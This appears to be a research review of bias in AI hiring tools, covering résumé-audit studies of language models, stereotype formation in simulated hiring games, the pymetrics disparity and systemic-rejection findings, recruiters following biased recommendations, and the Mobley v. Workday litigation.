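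Giving advice is different from judging résumés, but the result suggests that finding no effect of names doesn't prove a model ignores race. It may also help explain why Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who used explicit labels, found gaps of more than a point on a ten-point scale. In Rozado's experiment, adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen from 56.9% to 58.9%.

Simply having a name on a résumé can change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* compared résumés with and without names. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. A Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher when the résumé had either a man's or a woman's name. Comparing only named candidates could miss these effects, which would matter if software hid some applicants' names but not others'.

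### Whether models follow the human pattern

Job type predicts some of the differences in how language models treat men and women. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six mid-sized open-weight models 332,044 job advertisements from India and asked whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" should get an interview. The prompt said the two were equally qualified and gave no other information about them. The overall preference varied by model, with Ministral choosing the woman 1.4% of the time and Gemma 87.3%.

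The models agreed more on which jobs to recommend women for. They recommended women more often for personal care and men more often for construction. After the researchers adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women half the time, between 21% and 38% of the women would still have had to change occupations to be distributed across them as the men were.

Llama-3.1 chose women more often when the advertisement used communal language, and men more often when it referred to money, power or technology. These results resemble the lack-of-fit pattern among employers, but the models are old now, and a model given only "Mr." or "Ms." can do little except guess from the job.

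Rozado's models had full CVs and still favoured women more strongly in occupations with more women (r = .48). They showed no clear preference for men in any occupation, including carpentry. Employers, by contrast, switch from favouring men to favouring women where about 37% of workers are women, by Galos and Coppock's estimate.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi found a similar pattern when they compared jobs by the wording of their advertisements. Women scored 6.72 for jobs described in assertive language and 7.53 for those described in communal language, while men scored 6.85 and 7.11. Women therefore led men by 0.42 points in communal jobs and trailed by only 0.13 in assertive ones, though the researchers describe the result as a penalty for women in assertive jobs. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that job type made hardly any difference in Japan, where the models favored women about as strongly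 for finance managers and doctors as for nurses and secretaries.

Most recent models show either no racial gap or one that favors Black applicants, although common stereotypes would predict a bias against them. However, in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models label texts in 39 tasks and found that names associated with Black people still shifted the labels in line with racial stereotypes.

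Several researchers suspect that training has overcorrected for bias. After a model has learned from general text, its developer trains it further on judgements about which answers are acceptable. This could teach the model to avoid discriminating against women and minorities in obvious cases such as hiring, and even to favour them slightly, while leaving stereotypes in place for less obvious tasks. The timing of the reversal fits this explanation, but none of these audits tested it directly by comparing the same model before and after that training.

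None of them tested whether warmth and competence predict a model's choices either. A researcher could ask people to rate the names, as Gallo and colleagues did for the field experiments, and check whether models favour the names that sound warmer or more competent. As with the field experiments, the test would have to compare names within each race and sex, and it would need a model that treats those names differently. In Vohra and Ravikiran's data, leaving out any one of the 40 names hardly changed the results, so there would be very little difference between names for the ratings to predict.

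## What language models write about applicants, and the stereotypes they form

A gap in scores shows that a language model treats two groups differently, but not what it associates with each. A model that scores women slightly higher might still describe them as kinder and less forceful than men. Employers and applicants also use models to suggest salaries, write recommendations and draft résumés, and researchers can compare their output with the stereotypes people hold.

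### Salaries and recommendations for matched résumés

Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. All twelve had the same work history, education and skills, but they differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases. Women's versions used communal words such as "empathetic", and men's used agentic words such as "decisive", because people often describe women and men that way.

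Five models read every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure and as a senior expert with fairness training. They estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences.

Every model, in both roles, gave the men's versions a higher average salary. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average, or $756 to $2,715. When the models considered the whole profile, the senior role significantly narrowed the gap only for GPT-3.5, so telling a model that it has had fairness training does not reliably narrow it. Racial differences varied much more between models. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5, and none were for Llama.

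Language models often give different answers to the same request, so the small overlap between the job titles suggested for men and for women is not necessarily evidence of steering. In a small check with GPT-4o-mini and eight résumés, a man's and a woman's top five jobs overlapped about as much (.527, where 1 means identical lists) as two lists generated from the same prompt (.517). The first job listed was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men.

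The researchers analysed the recommendations with Nicolas and colleagues' dictionaries. The share of adjectives that were warmth words was 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the share that were agency words was 0.33 to 2.09 points lower. This matches the human stereotype, but the models had just read résumés that used the same kind of language. To allow for this, Keita and colleagues removed from both recommendations any adjective that appeared in only one of the two résumés. In the recruiter role, the warmth gap then nearly disappeared for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, but DeepSeek kept a gap of 1.26 points. The largest remaining agency gap was about half a point.

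### Separating the name from the description

To find out what raised the men's salaries, the researchers made four versions of 300 résumés. They combined a man's or a woman's name, title and pronouns with either the agentic or the communal description. The gap between the original men's and women's versions is then the sum of two parts:

total gap = effect of the name, title and pronouns + effect of the description

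The table gives each part as a percentage of the average salary for the original women's versions. An asterisk marks an effect that chance could explain.

| Model and role | Man's name, title and pronouns | Agentic description | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
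| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19* | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45* | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47* | +2.85 | +3.32 |

For DeepSeek as a recruiter, the name, title and pronouns account for 59% of the gap (1.47 ÷ 2.50). They had a detectable effect in four of the table's eight cases, while the description had a detectable effect in all eight.

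The name's effect is the clearer evidence of discrimination, because nothing relevant to the job changed with the name. The agentic descriptions included phrases such as "technical lead" and "business leader", which an employer might reasonably pay more for. Such descriptions could still lead to unequal pay if people describe equally good women in communal terms, as Madera and co-authors found in letters of recommendation.

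Names had little effect on how the models worded their recommendations. Only one of 16 estimates for warmth and agency was significant. GPT-4o-mini, as the senior expert, used a smaller share of agency words for men, which goes against the stereotype. So these models mostly repeated the stereotyped language they were given and added little of their own.

The salary gaps may not apply to current models, because several of the models tested are old. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the second experiment leaves out GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had already retired it. The gaps also favour men, whereas Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured women for interviews. Keita and colleagues note that both results could be right, because a model might favour women when it decides whom to interview and men when it estimates pay, but they did not test this.

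### When models write résumés as well as screen them

An applicant may use one model to write a résumé that another model then screens. Researchers at Bocconi University tested both steps in a study published in *PNAS* on 16 November 2026. Elass and colleagues (2024) had registered the study's plan in advance in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Models would write résumés for a woman, a man or a person of unstated gender, and then models would screen them.

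Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a program could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues' programs were right at most 68% of the time on biographies of real people, though the texts also differed in other ways. Because the applicants in the résumés were invented, the differences between men's and women's résumés came from the models, whereas differences between real men's and women's biographies may partly reflect differences in their work.

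Stanford University (2025) describes a study in Nature in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical women and men, and made the women younger and less experienced. That difference in experience could give a screener a reason to prefer the men, even without knowing anyone's gender.

The screening results followed the gender type of the occupation. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School, gives the main figures:

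- The average gap in scores across all occupations was close to zero.
- In the most segregated occupations, the gap was about 2.7%, to the disadvantage of whichever gender was in the minority.
- In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers were women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screen.
- The recommended salary was about 1.6% lower for women on average, or $79 a month on a salary of $5,000.

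Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern in artificial Mexican CVs, where a man's name raised scores for truck drivers and a woman's name raised them for nurses. Galos and Coppock estimate that human employers prefer men by between 2 and 3 points in occupations with so few women. The comparison is rough because the gap also depends on how many applicants pass, but it gives no reason to think the models were fairer than employers in these jobs. The salary gap did not cancel out across occupations, and it was similar in size to Keita and colleagues' result.

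Carrasco Farré suggests that earlier studies disagreed because opposite biases cancelled out. That can't explain every disagreement, since the 22 models Rozado tested showed no clear preference for men in any occupation. The method also matters, as Bot Mutiny reports that the PNAS results varied between models and ways of signalling gender.

According to Carrasco Farré, telling the models to be neutral hardly helped, and telling them to favour women changed scores by more than 20%. An employer who tried to correct a 2.7% gap this way would create a much larger one in the other direction.

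### How the two biases add up

An invented example shows how bias in writing and bias in screening combine. Suppose researchers vary the applicant's gender, both in what they tell the model that writes a résumé for a construction job and in what they tell the model that scores it out of 100.

| | Screener told it is a man | Screener told it is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a man | 80 | 79 |
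| Résumé written for a woman | 78 | 77 |

In practice, a man would score 80 and a woman 77. Two points of the gap come from the writing and one from the screening. Hiding the applicant's gender from the screener would remove only the point from screening. A matched-résumé test would also find only that point, because the text is identical under both names.

The two effects may not simply add together. For instance, a screener might react more strongly to communal language in a woman's résumé than in a man's. Real applicants also supply their own work history and can correct a draft, so the writing probably affects them less than it affects invented applicants.

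### Different words for the same jobs

A newer model may add stereotyped words even when the prompt contains none. In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 profiles of 12 male and 12 female Italian graduates under 35. Each profile stated only the person's gender, age, education, nationality, broad field and level of experience. They asked the model three times per profile for an ideal job, an industry and three adjectives.

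The suggested jobs and industries did not differ significantly between men and women (p = .27 and .38), but the adjectives did (p = .002).

| Type of adjective | For women | For men |
|---|---|---|
| Relational and emotional, such as "empathetic" | 27 | 11 |
| Leadership and influence, such as "persuasive" | 13 | 25 |
| Practical and reliable, such as "experienced" | 21 | 37 |

This is better evidence that a model holds the stereotype itself than Keita and colleagues' recommendations are. It also involves more than agency, since "experienced" is closer to competence, and the men and women had equal experience. But the profiles gave the model little except gender to base an adjective on. The statistical test also treats the adjectives as independent, although three came from every answer and nine from every profile, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The 72 job suggestions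 are too few to rule out a difference in the jobs suggested. GPT-5 suggested work in human resources five times for women and once for men.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of career essays written by a language model, found a similar mismatch. With a neutral prompt, the model gave stereotypically male occupations to 67.5% of both men and women, but a small gap in agentic language remained. With a biased prompt, it gave stereotypically female occupations to 93.5% of the women.

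A model can also have a stereotype that does not show in its decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) looked for directions in models' activations that represent expertise, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. Changing the activations along these directions changed whom the models hired. These activations differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The difference in activations might matter in closer decisions, though the experiment does not show that it would.

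### Dialect and covert stereotypes

In 2024, Hofmann and co-authors found nearly the reverse of the GPT-5 result. The language models they tested made positive statements about Black people when asked directly, but matched speakers of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use, with less prestigious jobs. Keita and colleagues cite this as a case in which training a model on people's preferences hid a bias without removing it.

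Those models are now old, but when Tonneau and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2, they also found that dialect had effects where names had almost none, though on advice and not on job matching. An audit that uses only names could therefore miss a bias that appears when an applicant writes a cover letter or answers a chatbot's questions.

### How a stereotype can form without a real difference

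All these stereotypes could have come from text that people wrote, but people can also form stereotypes from experience, even if the groups are exactly alike. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022), participants visited a fictional city with four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, they chose one person to help with a small business and earned a point worth one cent if that person helped. Afterwards they rated how warm and competent each group was.

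The researchers first simulated players who wanted to earn as many points as possible. Members of every group helped 90% of the time, but the players did not know this. They estimated each group's rate as:

estimated rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

A group that nobody has tried therefore starts at 50%. In each round, the player chooses a group with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the results so far. If one group has had *s* successes and no failures, and the player has not tried the other three, the chance of choosing it again is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*s* + 4). Suppose the player happens to start with the Tufa:

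| Results so far | Estimate for the Tufa | Estimate for each other group | Chance of choosing the Tufa next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 success | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 successes | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 successes | 86% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 successes | 92% | 50% | 79% |

After ten successes, the player is roughly right about the Tufa and badly wrong about everyone else. More experience does little to correct the error, because most of it is with the Tufa.

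Bad luck makes this worse. At that point, the player has about a 7% chance of choosing a Weki next. If the player does so and gets no help, the estimate for the Weki falls to 33%, and the chance of choosing one again falls to about 1%. The player would then probably never learn that the first Weki was an exception.

Simulated players who chose groups at random formed much more accurate impressions, so the error came from how players chose groups. Bai and colleagues then reproduced the effect in two online experiments with 2,404 adults. The effect can arise without dislike or a false initial belief.

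Employers, too, see how the people they hire perform but not how the people they reject would have performed. However, employers also have résumés to go on, and may wait months to learn whether a hire was good. The effect also depends on a high success rate, since a player whose first choices mostly failed would keep trying other groups.

The theory has more trouble explaining stereotypes that many employers share. If chance decides which group gets an early lead, different employers should end up favouring different groups. In the simulations, players who began with a preference for one group settled on it faster, so a belief that employers already share could push them all in the same direction. In that case, the theory would explain why the belief lasts but not where it came from.

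### The hiring game with language models

Bai and Griffiths later tested language models in a similar way with researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), each model assigned members of the four invented groups to jobs and was told after each decision whether the hire had succeeded. Every candidate was equally likely to succeed in every job, but after a Tufa failed as a doctor, a model could still generalize that the Tufa make bad doctors.

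The models sorted the groups into different jobs more strongly than human participants had. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, reports that of the 15 models the researchers tested, OpenAI's o3 sorted the groups most strongly. Within a family of models, newer and larger ones sorted more strongly. Wu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model is better at noticing which assignments worked and repeating them, while a weaker one chooses more randomly. Because the patterns here were due to chance, being better at finding them made the outcome less fair.

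Because the groups were invented, the models could not simply have copied existing stereotypes of them. Removing human stereotypes from a model therefore would not stop it from forming new ones, and a matched-résumé test before the model goes into use would not detect them. But a model can form stereotypes this way only if it receives feedback on earlier hires, so a tool that evaluates each résumé separately, with no record of previous outcomes, would not do so.

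Even a test during use could miss these stereotypes. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) studied groups of AI agents that the researchers identified only by number. Stereotypes formed within individual runs, but no agent was consistently favoured or disfavoured across runs. If the same thing happened at many companies, an average across them would show no bias, even though each company treated some group unfairly.

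Wu and colleagues tried several remedies. Most did little to reduce the sorting, but explicitly rewarding the models for exploring reduced it reliably. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) applies the same idea to a screening algorithm, which gives extra credit to applicants whose quality is uncertain because the employer would learn more from hiring them. This can give more opportunities to groups with few members in the company's records, even if the algorithm has no diversity goal.

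In the game, exploration does not lower the average quality of hires, because all the groups are equally good. A real employer does not know in advance whether groups are equally good, and *Hiring as Exploration* warns that trying applicants the employer is less certain about could lower the quality of the people hired. Any drop in quality would be immediate, while the information gained helps only with later hires, so an employer who fills few vacancies has less reason to explore than one who hires thousands of people a year.

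## Screening tools in use and the recruiters who rely on them

Matched-résumé tests of language models give conflicting results, and none of them shows what happens to people who apply for real jobs. Companies that sell screening software rarely let outsiders see their data, but pymetrics gave researchers its records from December 2018 to December 2022 under an agreement that barred the company from editing or vetoing their work. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) used these records in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* to follow 3.4 million people who submitted 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

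Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and altruism. For each position, pymetrics trains a program to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database, based only on how they played. The program gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of applicants.

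Some of these traits resemble warmth and competence, but the program measures how an individual plays, not what people believe about that person's group. Its input doesn't include the applicant's name, résumé or any other writing. The results therefore show disparities in screening that employers actually used, but they are not evidence that software learns stereotypes from language.

### The four-fifths rule

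US regulators look for adverse impact by comparing how often a tool selects each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 indicates adverse impact, provided that chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
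|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 140 of 200 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.86 |
| Both together | 220 of 400 (55%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.92 |

The finance job has a ratio below 0.8. To check whether chance could explain it, divide the gap by its standard error. The tool recommended half of the 400 finance applicants, so:

*z* = (0.40 − 0.60) ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = −4

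A *z* beyond ±1.96 is statistically significant, so the finance job shows adverse impact against Black applicants. With only 20 applicants in each group, the same rates would give a *z* of about −1.3, and the job would pass the test. The two jobs also pass when combined, because Black applicants' advantage in the warehouse job offsets half of their disadvantage in finance.

An employer can discriminate and still satisfy the four-fifths rule. The large companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment contacted 23% of applicants with Black names and 25% of those with White names, a ratio of 0.92, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.8. Adverse impact also does not make a tool illegal by itself. It can justify an investigation, but a court may consider whether a less discriminatory tool would have met the same business need.

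### What pooling hid

In *AI for hiring in context* (2023), Sara Kassir and other researchers at pymetrics pooled applications for different positions and reported no group differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under the rule. Bommasani and colleagues also found no adverse impact when they pooled applications. They then tested separately each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

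| Applicants | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, and Asian applicants sent 14.74% of theirs to positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, describes these as percentages of applicants, but the share of applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.7% for Black applicants and 18.5% for Asian applicants.

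If the software had recommended every group at these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Those are roughly 7% of all applications from Black applicants and 4% of those from Asian applicants, so the software did not wrongly reject a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

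The percentages in the table are corrected for the number of positions tested. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact against Black applicants. Even with it, the rule exaggerates chance differences because it compares each group with whichever group did best at that position. But if this had caused many false alarms, the researchers should also have found adverse impact against Hispanic applicants fairly often, since about as many Hispanic as Black applicants stated their race. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the data may miss many affected positions.

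The researchers do not know why the disparities arose. Sarah Bana guessed in an interview with Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*) that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, a balloon-popping game measures risk tolerance, which may depend on whether someone has ever been poor. She also suspected that the employees whose play serves as the model are not very diverse, a problem that may also have affected Amazon's recruiting tool. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not check whether the scores predicted performance equally well for each group.

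Pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that it had constrained seven models during training to do so. A model that passes such a check on its training data can still produce disparities among later applicants. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

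Pooling data can also weaken official audits. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's example calculation appears to merge data from different positions and employers. A vendor could pass such an audit despite the disparities found here.

### Rejected everywhere

Someone turned down by one employer can usually try another, but this helps less if both use the same software. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, predicted that when companies share screening systems, more people will be rejected everywhere they apply, which the researchers call systemic rejection.

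In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position independently rejected half of its applicants, about 6% of people would be rejected from all four (0.5⁴) and 0.1% from all ten (0.5¹⁰). The researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also lower than the observed rates.

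Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them when the person applies to other employers. A second application during that time is therefore assessed on the same results, usually by a different model. Because 42 models were used for positions at more than one company, an applicant could get the same judgement twice, though few people applied to two positions that shared a model.

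To see whether this happens without a common vendor, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed Kline and colleagues' experiment. The number of fictitious applicants rejected by every employer they applied to was about what independent decisions would produce. But this is limited evidence about real hiring, because Kline and colleagues made their applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one may be rejected everywhere even if each employer judges independently. A fairer comparison would follow real people as they apply to employers that use different vendors.

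The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. Even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them. When the researchers limited each person to jobs that similar applicants had sought, the risk of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. Most people in the data applied to only one position through pymetrics, so few were at risk of repeated rejection by its software alone.

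*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much this matters, arguing that passing a screen often does little for an applicant who does not get the job. That is true of applicants no recruiter would have chosen. But others might have impressed a recruiter who saw their applications, and the pymetrics data cannot show how many such applicants there were.

Software can also be unfair because its scores are inconsistent. For Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026, investigators submitted identical CVs to identical job listings on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Each platform gave the same CV different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to determine whether an applicant would be interviewed or rejected. CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT versions left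 out the names of employers and universities.

This test measured consistency and did not compare groups. Random variation makes the same person less likely to be rejected everywhere, but it also means that a rejection may have nothing to do with the applicant.

### Recruiters who see a recommendation

Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. Recruiters with fewer applications sometimes overrule the software. In one study the researchers cite, recruiters shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time. Many employers rely on this human review to catch a tool's mistakes.

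Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, who had tested embedding models on résumés in 2024, examined this with two other researchers in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 Americans recruited online. For each decision, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two White candidates and two from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian) were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Choosing three qualified candidates therefore meant favouring one group.

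Participants first chose without help and then saw recommendations that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had set these recommendations to be neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose both White candidates and only one of the others.

| Recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
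| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Only the White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed completely biased recommendations 85% to 91% of the time, whichever group the recommendations favoured. They also copied milder bias closely. For high-status jobs, when the recommendations favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor quality often followed them.

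This is strong evidence that a recommendation can sway people who have little other information. But the four good candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the recommendation without choosing someone weaker, and they could not choose equal numbers from each group. A recruiter might resist more if the software recommended a visibly weaker candidate. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, and none had to work with the people they chose.

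About half of the participants took an Implicit Association Test on race and status before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. Wilson and colleagues report that taking it first made people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but the evidence for this is thin. The order of the tasks seemed to matter differently for high-status and low-status jobs (*p* = .006), but none of the direct comparisons between people who took the test first and those who took it last was significant.

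Participants also answered the stereotype content model's questions about competence, and their answers favoured White people strongly over Black and Hispanic people but only slightly over Asian people. Yet in an exploratory analysis, neither these answers nor participants' scores on the association test helped predict whom they chose. The recommendation affected participants' choices in this experiment much more than their own stereotypes did.

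Other research is mixed on whether people increase or reduce a tool's bias. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a large company, by Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis, which found that human judgements were more discriminatory with algorithmic recommendations than without them. They also cite studies in which following an algorithm led employers to better or less traditional candidates. The effect may therefore depend on whether the tool is more or less biased than the recruiter, and an employer cannot learn this by testing only the tool.

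### The case against Workday

American courts have not settled how far software vendors are responsible for such disparities. Federal agencies are now less likely to pursue the question because President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs can still rely on that theory.

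The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. Workday denies discriminating and told ITPro (*'The claims in the suit are false'*) that its tools consider only qualifications and leave decisions to its customers. In July 2024, the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate-impact claims, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue the age claim together (order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*), and more than 15,000 have since joined. In 2026, according to the rulings listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court kept the claims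 under California law, refused Workday an early appeal on the age claim, and let the company withhold its bias-testing data as legally privileged. In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent applicants nationwide (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, from Reuters). Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.
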